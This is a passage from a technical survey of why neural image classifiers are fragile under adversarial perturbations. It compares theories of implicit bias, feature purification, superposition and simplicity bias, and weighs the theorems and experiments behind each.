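$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

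The points must therefore be nearly orthogonal, and there can't be many of them. The theorem gives a single vector $z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, for some $\eta > 0$, that reverses the network's prediction on every training example when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$.

By contrast, a network built like the robust one above withstands perturbations of up to $\frac{1-a}{4}\sqrt{d}$ if no two points have an inner product larger than $ad$ in absolute value, for some $a < 1$. This construction needs at least $m$ hidden units. No network could do much better, because the points are only about $\sqrt{d}$ apart. If $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the points are almost exactly orthogonal, the trained network fails under perturbations whose size stays constant as $d$ grows, while the best robust network withstands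 perturbations whose size grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

The proof starts from one of the KKT conditions, which gives every hidden unit's weights as a sum over the training points:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates unit $j$ and 0 if it doesn't (at the switching point it can take any value in between). The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and each is zero unless example $i$ has a score of magnitude exactly 1 with the correct sign. The argument for a positive example has four steps.

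1. Every training example has a score of exactly 1 in the right direction. If one had a higher score, its own multiplier would be zero, so its score would have to come from other points that are nearly orthogonal to it. That would take such a large multiplier on one of those points that its own score would also exceed 1, which contradicts its having a multiplier above zero.
2. Subtracting $z$ lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight. Such a unit's weights contain positive examples with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign, as $z$ does, so the two vectors have a positive inner product.
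3. The same change raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight. Some of these units may start below zero, where a small rise has no effect on the output. But they can't start far below, and the first part of the perturbation brings them all up to zero.
4. The rest of the perturbation raises the combined output of these units by at least 2. A short vector is enough because the units already have to give the negative training examples a score of $-1$, so their weights can't be very small. The score of the positive example falls from $1$ to $-1$ or below.

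The perturbation is short because it uses a small fraction, roughly $1/m$, of each training point. The effects of these pieces on the score add up directly, but the pieces are nearly orthogonal, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. Adding $m$ pieces of length $\sqrt{d}/m$ therefore gives a perturbation of length only about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

The theorem holds for any network width and any starting parameters, provided that training fits the data. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, and the fooling perturbation hardly changed. They also trained on up to $d^{1.5}$ points in $d$ dimensions, well past the theorem's limit. One short vector still fooled the network on every point whose score was within 10% of the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the training set.

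These experiments used random points with random labels, so the data had no useful features, robust or not, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The networks were still fragile, which supports the claim that training alone can cause fragility. But the experiments provide little evidence about features that also work on new images, and the theorem covers only the training points.

### Clusters that allow generalisation

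Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new data by replacing the individual points with clusters. Their distribution has $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt{d}$. To draw an example, one picks a cluster at random and adds normal noise with variance $\sigma^2 \le 1$ to every coordinate of its centre. All examples from a cluster have the same label. The centres must be nearly orthogonal in the following sense:

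$$k\left(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1}{10}$$

With at least $k \ln^2 d$ training examples and a large enough $d$, any two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies almost all new examples correctly. The training set can be much larger than $d$, and the network can have far more parameters than it needs. Yet a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses almost all of its predictions on new examples. For the same data, a network with one unit per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and bias $-2$, is robust to perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$.

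The intuition comes from a linear classifier with weights $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j\mu_j$. It gives examples a score close to their label, but its score can change along all $k$ cluster directions at once. Its gradient has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a step of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to reverse the score's sign. Most of the proof shows that the trained network, although nonlinear, is still sensitive to all $k$ directions around every example. The robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the example's own cluster.

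This model connects the training algorithm with the view that non-robust features are real patterns. The fooling direction $u = \sum_j y_j\mu_j$ is itself an excellent feature, because the sign of $u^\top x$ predicts almost every label. If the clusters are tight, Goh's formula gives this feature a robust usefulness of about

$$1 - \varepsilon\sqrt{k/d}$$

which reaches zero at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d/k}$. So it is a useful non-robust feature at any larger budget, while the cluster centres provide robust ones that predict the label equally well. The direction depends only on the data distribution, so the same perturbation works against every network that training could reach. That gives a simple explanation of transfer.

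The same data can be classified robustly. Frei and colleagues note that if the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also accurate on new examples. Fooling it takes a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

### Averages, single clusters and a different activation

The KKT results show that the trained network is fragile but don't give its weights. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows the weights through gradient descent on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. From a small random initialisation, each hidden unit's weights come to contain a nearly equal mixture of many cluster centres. The network can separate the classes using these averages without telling the clusters apart.

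They then changed the labels but kept the data and the kind of network the same. A network trained to predict each point's cluster, rather than just its class, learned each cluster's centre separately. The two-class classifier derived from it withstood perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible order. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

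Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function instead. Their data model has $K$ clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. A classifier built from the average direction of each class can be fooled by a perturbation of size about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.32 for ten clusters. A classifier with a separate unit for each cluster can withstand perturbations of almost $\sqrt{2}/2$, about 0.71, however many clusters there are. The centres are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so any classifier's boundary must come within half that distance of at least one centre.

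Their activation, which they call polynomial ReLU, is

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With $p = 1$ this is ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so a unit responds weakly to inputs that don't closely match its weights.

This changes what the units learn because training from very small weights has two phases. The units first change direction while staying small, and only then grow. In the first phase, each cluster centre that activates a unit pulls on the unit's direction with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre of its class and 0.3 with another. With $p = 1$ both centres pull equally, so the unit moves towards their average. With $p = 3$ the pulls are in the ratio $0.36 : 0.09$, or four to one.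 The unit starts as a two-to-one mixture, so it turns towards the nearer centre, and its preference for that centre keeps growing. (At $p = 2$, the two-to-one mixture would stay as it is.)

Min and Vidal proved the two fooling distances for classifiers they wrote down by hand. They conjectured that training reaches those classifiers, but proved only a partial result about the first phase of training, using the exact cluster centres as training data. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, overstate this result when they describe the robust case as proved for gradient flow. *Feature Averaging* settles the other half of the conjecture, about ordinary ReLU, in the setting it studies.

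The experiments support the conjecture. Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on data from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with starting weights of about $10^{-7}$. The units learned the two class averages with $p = 1$ and the ten individual centres with $p = 3$. On handwritten digits labelled only as odd or even, networks with a larger $p$ were also more robust, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their units did not learn individual digits, and a larger $p$ helped even when the task was to identify the digit. The new activation may therefore improve robustness on real images for a reason other than the one in the theory.

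### Strong, rare features and weak, widespread ones

Clusters are a poor description of photographs, where several clues to the class appear together in one image. Li and Li's model is closer to this. An image consists of $P$ patches, and each class $y$ has a robust pattern $u_y$ and a non-robust pattern $v_y$. All the patterns have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Each patch contains one of its class's two patterns plus random noise $\xi_p$:

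$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad\text{or}\quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p$$

The two patterns differ in strength and in spread.

- **Strength:** every $\alpha_p$ is much larger than every $\beta_p$. The non-robust pattern is only about as large as the noise in its patch.
- **Spread:** the non-robust pattern appears in so many patches that $\sum \beta_p^\tau$ is much larger than $\sum \alpha_p^\tau$, where each sum covers the patches with that pattern. The constant $\tau$ is at least 3 in the analysis.

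A cat's ears would be a strong pattern in a few patches, and its fur texture would be a weak pattern in many. The adversary's $\ell_\infty$ budget is of the same order as $\beta_p$, so the adversary can erase the weak pattern and replace it with another class's, but it can't remove the strong one.

Either pattern is enough to classify nearly all clean images, and Li and Li show that the training loss can approach zero with either. Standard training learns mainly the non-robust one. They prove this for a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation is close to a cubic for small inputs and linear for large ones. Let $A$ and $B$ be the amounts of $u_y$ and $v_y$ in one filter. Early in training, both grow in proportion to their own square and to a sum of cubes:

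$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum \alpha_p^3 \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum \beta_p^3$$

In the paper's simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The second is less than twice the first, but growth of this kind accelerates. If both amounts start out equal and follow these equations continuously, then by the time $B$ is arbitrarily large, $A$ has grown to only 15/7 of its starting value. By then the network already fits the data, so the gradient becomes very small and the robust pattern never catches up.

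The result depends on how strong the robust patch is and how many patches the non-robust pattern fills. If the robust patch had strength 2.5, its cube would be 15.6 and standard training would prefer the robust pattern. If the robust patch is ten times as strong as each of the others, standard training prefers the non-robust pattern only if that pattern fills more than a thousand patches. The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs meet this condition, which has to be tested empirically. When training prefers the non-robust pattern, it does so because the robust pattern grows more slowly, which resembles a preference for features that are easy to learn.

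Adversarial training starts in the same way. But as the network comes to rely on the non-robust pattern, the attack removes more of it from the training images, until that reliance stops growing. The network's reliance on the robust pattern keeps growing because the attack can weaken that pattern by only a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha_p$. In the simulation, $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 and this fraction is 0.6, so the growth rate of $A$ can't fall below $(1 - 0.6)^3$, or about 6%, of its normal value. The simulated network first reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy, and began to learn the robust pattern after about 150 passes through the data. The proof assumes a single-step gradient attack, so it doesn't cover PGD.

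Li and Li also tracked both kinds of feature during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They built test images that matched the internal representation of either a standard or an adversarially trained network. As standard training went on, the new networks did better on images built from the standard network than on those built from the adversarially trained one, while adversarial training favoured robust features. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a standard network should do well on images built from another standard network's representation, regardless of why the two networks are similar.

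### Which assumptions photographs fail to meet

The results rest on different assumptions:

| Source | Data | Initialisation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal points | Any that leads to a fit | Limit of endless training |
| Frei and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal clusters | Any that leads to a fit | Limit of endless training |
| Li and colleagues | Exactly orthogonal clusters | Small | Finite training |
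| Min and Vidal | Exactly orthogonal clusters | Small | Constructed classifiers; training conjectured |
| Li and Li | Orthogonal patterns in patches | Small and random | Finite training |

Small initialisation is therefore not essential to the fragility of ReLU networks, since the first two theorems don't require it. Near-orthogonality matters much more, and it is very restrictive for images of CIFAR-10's size. Even if the points are exactly orthogonal, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows at most 1,024 training images, whereas two CIFAR-10 classes have 10,000. The condition on clusters allows at most 307 clusters, and only if their centres are exactly orthogonal and there is almost no noise. Noise with a standard deviation of just $1/\sqrt{d}$ lowers the limit to nine, and with $\sigma = 1$ the condition can't hold in 3,072 dimensions. Photographs are also far from orthogonal as vectors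 of pixel values, because those values are never negative and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

By a rough calculation, the theorems don't cover perturbations as small as those that fool real networks. In the cluster model, the fooling perturbation is shorter than the image by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, ignoring constants. A CIFAR-10 image whose values are all around 0.5 has a length of about 28, and a perturbation of length 0.5 fooled the standard ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues on every test image. That is a factor of 55, which would take about 3,000 nearly orthogonal clusters, roughly as many as the image has values and more than the theorems allow. Real images may well have thousands of weakly related directions that matter for classification, and the experiments with $d^{1.5}$ points suggest that the effect persists outside the theorems' conditions.

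Another gap is that the proofs of fragility are for two-layer networks, while the theorem about margins in parameter space also covers deeper homogeneous networks. A residual network isn't even homogeneous, because scaling its parameters changes the learned part $F(x)$ of a layer but not the added input $x$.

The limit of endless training may also be a poor guide to the networks people train in practice. To get close to it, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. Smorodinsky and colleagues measured how slowly training approaches the limit in a very simple case, with two hidden units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Here the implicit bias favours robustness, since the decision boundary moves towards zero, as far as possible from both points. After $t$ steps, its distance from zero shrinks roughly like $c/\ln t$, where $c$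 depends on the starting parameters. Halving that distance therefore means squaring the number of steps. A boundary that is off by 0.2 after a thousand steps would be off by 0.1 after a million and 0.05 after a trillion.

Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that a bias towards robust solutions may have little practical use, and they think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster. Li and colleagues point out that slow convergence would equally weaken the theorems in which training converges to a non-robust solution. The analyses of finite training avoid this problem, but only for data whose clusters or patterns are exactly orthogonal.

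## The view that networks store robust features impurely

A network may learn the robust features and still be fragile if it stores each one together with small traces of others, because an attack can exploit those traces. On this view, a network's fragility often comes from how it represents the robust patterns rather than from a separate pattern in the photographs.

### How standard training mixes features

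Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, worked this idea out for a model of images known as sparse coding:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi$$

The orthogonal unit vectors $M_j$ are the ingredients of every image. The number $z_j$ is the amount of ingredient $j$ in the image, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ amounts are non-zero, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The label $y$ is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where the weights $w^*_j$ all have similar sizes. A single ingredient is a robust feature because its amount is at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ whenever it is present, so a small perturbation can neither hide an ingredient that is present nor mimic one that is absent.

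The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which responds only when the magnitude of its input exceeds a threshold. Training has two phases.

1. By chance, some units start out slightly more aligned with one ingredient than with the rest. That alignment grows faster than the others, and the unit comes to specialise in the ingredient.
2. The loss then begins to fall, and every gradient step also adds a little of all the other ingredients to each unit. The push towards the combined direction $\sum_j w^*_j M_j$ is the average of
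$$q(x,y)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{unit active}]\cdot y\sum_j w^*_j z_j$$
where $q$ is again the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. None of the three factors can be negative, the last because $y$ is the sign of that very sum. The push therefore never changes direction.

A typical specialised unit ends up, apart from its overall scale, with the weights

$$w \approx M_j + c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

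for some constant $c$. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a *dense mixture*, because it contains a trace of nearly every ingredient. The ingredients are orthogonal, so the mixture doesn't come from any similarity between them. Even a network that starts with pure ingredients will pick up mixtures if standard training continues.

### Why the mixtures matter only under attack

Suppose there are a million ingredients, and each image contains 400 of them in amounts of $0.05$ or $-0.05$. Suppose also that there is no noise, that $c$ and all the $w^*_j$ equal 1, and that the network has one unit per ingredient, each with a threshold of 0.025. An image of length 1 whose amounts add up to 1 then has a positive label.

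On this image, an active unit gets 0.05 or $-0.05$ from its own ingredient and only 0.0004 from its mixture. The network's output is 0.66, of which the ingredients supply 0.5 and the mixtures 0.16. Both parts push the output towards the true label, so standard training does not penalise the mixtures.

An adversary can subtract the same tiny amount from all million ingredients. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes each ingredient by $\varepsilon/1000$, but a unit's mixture adds up a million of these changes, so its input falls by about $0.4\varepsilon$. With 400 active units, the output falls by about $160\varepsilon$, so a perturbation of length 0.0041 is enough to cancel it.

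If the units stored pure ingredients, the adversary would need a perturbation of length 0.025, about six times as long. A linear classifier that adds up all the amounts would fail at a length of 0.001, because it has no thresholds to discard faint signals. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust on this kind of data. This fits the earlier finding by Mądry and colleagues that robustness requires a larger network than clean accuracy does.

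In their main theorem, standard training produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. This holds even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting isn't the cause. A network that stored the features purely would fit the data equally well, so this is another case of implicit bias. The same perturbation transfers between networks, as in the cluster model of Frei and colleagues.

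Adversarial training removes the mixtures because its perturbed images align with them far more closely than clean images do, so the mixtures raise the loss. Removing them takes only a small change to the weights. In the theorem, training against a single-step gradient attack is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. The proof simplifies the training by keeping the output weights fixed and raising the thresholds on a set schedule.

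### Experiments on purification

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same small correction in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They first trained the network adversarially, then froze its early layers, randomly reinitialized the later ones, and retrained those with standard training followed by adversarial training. The final adversarial stage took robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% and clean accuracy from over 80% to over 65%, yet the weights of most units in the layer under study still pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

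The change is small partly because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the last stage once accuracy had recovered. They did this because longer training could move individual units much further. The 0% is more striking, because the later layers received the output of layers that had learned robust features, and standard training still built a fragile classifier from it.

They also tried to rebuild images and adversarial perturbations from as few of a robust network's features as possible. Real images needed few features. Perturbations that fooled a standard network needed many more than those that fooled a robust one, as expected if the standard network's perturbations run along dense mixtures. But a perturbation made of many weak patterns from real photographs would also need many features, so this result doesn't favour either view.

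### Non-robust parts of robust patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked what the non-robust features of a standard network respond to. They distinguished three types:

- **Type A** features are robust and respond to large patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
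- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

Type B features are *entangled* with robust ones, because the same object produces both. To find out whether networks learn Type B features, Springer and colleagues trained networks on the random-label and shifted-label sets, which favour non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified images, which were rebuilt from test images to match the internal representation of an adversarially trained network. If the networks had learned only Type C features, those images should have contained no features they could use.

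| Data and training set | Original test images | Robustified, ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random-label | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted-label | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random-label | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, shifted-label | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

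The budgets are those of the adversarially trained networks used to rebuild the images. Leaked robust features can explain some of the random-label accuracy, so the shifted-label rows matter most. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in those rows is only one to four points above chance. It appears to be much further above chance on ImageNet-9, where Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%. But ImageNet-9 has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, and if the class sizes are as uneven here as they are there, 11.1% is not a safe baseline.

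Adversarial training also doesn't remove every non-robust feature from a network, so the robustified images may contain some ordinary non-robust features. I expect this to matter most at ε = 1/16, where the network was trained against only very small perturbations. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for Type B features and doesn't rule out Type C.

Springer and colleagues' second test measured how well attacks transfer between networks. If networks share robust patterns more widely than non-robust ones, an attack computed on a slightly robust network should transfer better than one computed on a standard network. They computed targeted perturbations of length up to 2 on ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, then applied them to standard networks with other architectures. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 rarely produced the target label. Those from a ResNet-50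 trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16 did so far more often, but the advantage shrank for much more robust sources. For untargeted attacks, which only need to cause some error, the gain was slight.

So a little adversarial training makes a network's features more like those of other networks. This is consistent with entanglement, but it would also happen if adversarial training only removed flaws specific to one network. Also, an attack of length 2 is 32 times as large as the attacks of length 1/16 that the best source networks were trained to resist, so it can change many features that count as robust at 1/16.

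### More features than dimensions

A network can also store features impurely because it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied layers that represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call *superposition*. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space. A layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so any further features must overlap with others.

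Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The second term is *interference* from the other features. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores several features, two of them in the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If an input contains feature 1 at strength 1 and no feature 2, the reading for feature 2 is 0.6. The network can suppress this error by ignoring any reading below 0.7. But if an adversary raises feature 1 from 1 to 1.2, the reading for feature 2 becomes 0.72, and the network registers a feature that the input doesn't contain.

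With more features, the adversary can spread the change out. For example, a network might store 500 features in 100 dimensions, each overlapping with every other by $0.1$ or $-0.1$. If the adversary moves 499 of them by about 0.0045 each, with the right signs, the total change has length 0.1 and shifts the reading for the remaining feature by 0.22. A change of the same length to that feature alone would shift its reading by only 0.1.

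Superposition is still worthwhile when features are sparse, because few are active together and interference is usually small. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. When most features were usually present, the networks stored only as many features as they had hidden dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in *antipodal pairs* that point in opposite directions. Such pairs do little harm because when one feature is active, its partner gets a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples.

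### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed antipodal pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, but comparing networks trained on the same data avoids this problem. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and standard networks had about twice as much interference as robust ones.

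Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier whose true label they could recompute after every attack. The input contains evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the class with the most evidence is the label. A linear map $W_e$ compresses the evidence into $m$ dimensions, and a vector $w_c$ reads out the score for class $c$. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation from class $s$ to class $t$ is then proportional to

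$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

A perturbation along $w_t - w_s$ also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, according to how much their directions overlap with it. PGD perturbations pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is only weak evidence for superposition, because the gradient in a linear network has this direction with or without it. The results when $m$ equalled $k$, so that every class could have its own dimension, are stronger evidence. In that case, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true label.

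The arrangement of the features also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes tended to appear together in a fixed circular order, the networks found nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In this case, the statistics of the data explain the transfer, even though no pattern in the data is itself fragile. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a feature that is robust in a network that stores it separately can be fragile in a network where it interferes with other features.

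The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten, so the geometry of the final layer best explains attacks in networks too inaccurate for most uses. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect to the narrow layer, and earlier layers may also have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

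Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of standard ones, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The large increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that works through many interfering features, but it could also occur if PGD produces activations unlike any the autoencoder has learned to rebuild.

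### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated why adversarial training has this effect. He used the same kind of toy network, again with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, but chose in advance which features were robust. He multiplied the strengths of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of the other 70, "non-robust" features by 0.2. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01.

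The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi suggests that adversarial training removes these features because an attack on one adds directly to the loss, and because they interfere with the reconstruction of other features. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained network needs less superposition. The features it kept tended to form antipodal pairs, an arrangement that fits 30 features into 15 of the network's 20 dimensions.

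The data nearly guarantee this result. When a tenth of the features are active, the attack has a length of about 0.9, while an active non-robust feature has a strength of about 0.19 and a robust one about 5.7. The adversary can therefore completely overwrite a non-robust feature but hardly disturb a robust one. The task is also to restore the input rather than predict a label, so none of the features is "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates theirs.

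The evidence that interference contributes is weaker. Elimadi found more harmful interference among the dropped features than among the retained ones, but he rescaled the direction vectors before measuring it. A dropped feature's vector has almost zero length, so its rescaled direction may mean very little. The published formula also sums overlaps between hidden dimensions instead of between features, which is presumably a mistake.

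Elimadi's account conflicts with feature purification. Allen-Zhu and Li say that adversarial training cleans a small part of each non-robust feature a network has learned, rather than removing the feature. In Elimadi's experiment, adversarial training discards whole features, which were separate components of the data from the start. The result therefore fits the view that non-robust features are real patterns in the data at least as well as the view that they are by-products of how networks store robust features.

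### Why a new network can learn from the perturbations

Impure storage can explain why a perturbation fools the source network, but it needs a further step to explain why a new network trained on the shifted-label set classifies clean photographs correctly. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this. The formula of Stevinson and colleagues suggests that this explanation isn't enough. Their perturbation adds a little evidence for the target class and removes a little for the original class. In the random-label set, that would be leakage of a robust feature. In the shifted-label set, every image still contains the most evidence for its original class, so a new network would mostly learn to match robust features to the shifted labels. It would learn the true classes only if the perturbation also contained some other pattern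 that predicts the label in clean images.

Entanglement provides such a pattern, since the texture of a dog's nose is present in clean photographs of dogs. The dense direction described by Allen-Zhu and Li is another example. Without noise, the label is the sign of an image's projection onto $\sum_j w^*_j M_j$, so the direction that makes the network fragile also predicts the label perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that the relabelled sets work by adding dense mixtures to the training images.

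The million-ingredient example supports this. If we give every image the opposite label and a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the dense direction towards that label, and then apply the averaging rule from the earlier illustration, the images contribute a weight of about $-0.0008$ along the dense direction and the perturbations contribute $\varepsilon$. The new classifier is therefore right on every clean image if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0008, which is less than the 0.0041 needed to fool the source. However, a network with thresholds might still learn the shifted robust rule from the same images.

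If this answer is right, part of the original claim is wrong, because the dense direction is a useful non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. The data contain the fragile pattern, and standard training adds it to units that would classify clean images just as well without it.

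## The view that networks take whatever is easiest to learn

Another explanation comes from research on larger, more visible failures, such as a network that recognises cows only when they stand on grass. Researchers often attribute these failures to a tendency of networks to learn whatever is easiest. If non-robust features are easier to learn than robust ones, the same tendency would explain why standard training picks them up even when robust features would be enough.

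### Shortcuts and non-robust features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. A shortcut does both, but fails when the distribution changes in a way that would leave the intended rule still working.

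To illustrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

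A shortcut fails when conditions change, while a non-robust feature fails under a tiny perturbation. A feature can have either weakness without the other:

| | Survives a tiny perturbation | Fails under a tiny perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when conditions change | Grass behind a cow | Faint noise from one hospital's scanner |
| Holds when conditions change | The shape of a cow | A hairline fracture a few pixels wide |

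Grass is a robust shortcut for recognizing cows because no tiny perturbation can turn a meadow into a beach, but it doesn't help when the cow is on a beach. A fracture isn't a shortcut, since doctors at any hospital would look for it, but an adversary could hide it by slightly brightening a few pixels. The texture of a dog's nose, which Springer and colleagues used as an example of a non-robust feature, probably isn't a shortcut either, since it is present wherever the dog is. The scanner and fracture examples are hypothetical.

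Geirhos and colleagues count adversarial attacks among the changes in conditions that can reveal a shortcut, and think that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning. But if an attack counts as a change in conditions, every non-robust feature is a shortcut by definition. Comparing non-robust features with shortcuts is only informative if the conditions change without an adversary, such as when images have a new background or come from a new hospital.

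### Simple features and complex ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models, and researchers often credit it with helping networks to generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure simplicity exactly. Each input coordinate is a feature. In a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

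One dataset had a linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with five bands. Each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling the other 49 together didn't change its predictions and barely changed its scores. The same happened with 249 complex features and one simple one. But networks trained without the linear coordinate learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

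Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class combined a 0 with a car, and images in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of deep network, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digits, although one of the four could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The preference can even reduce clean accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the linear feature and classified about 95% of the test examples correctly. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the fragile classifier was also the most accurate one possible.

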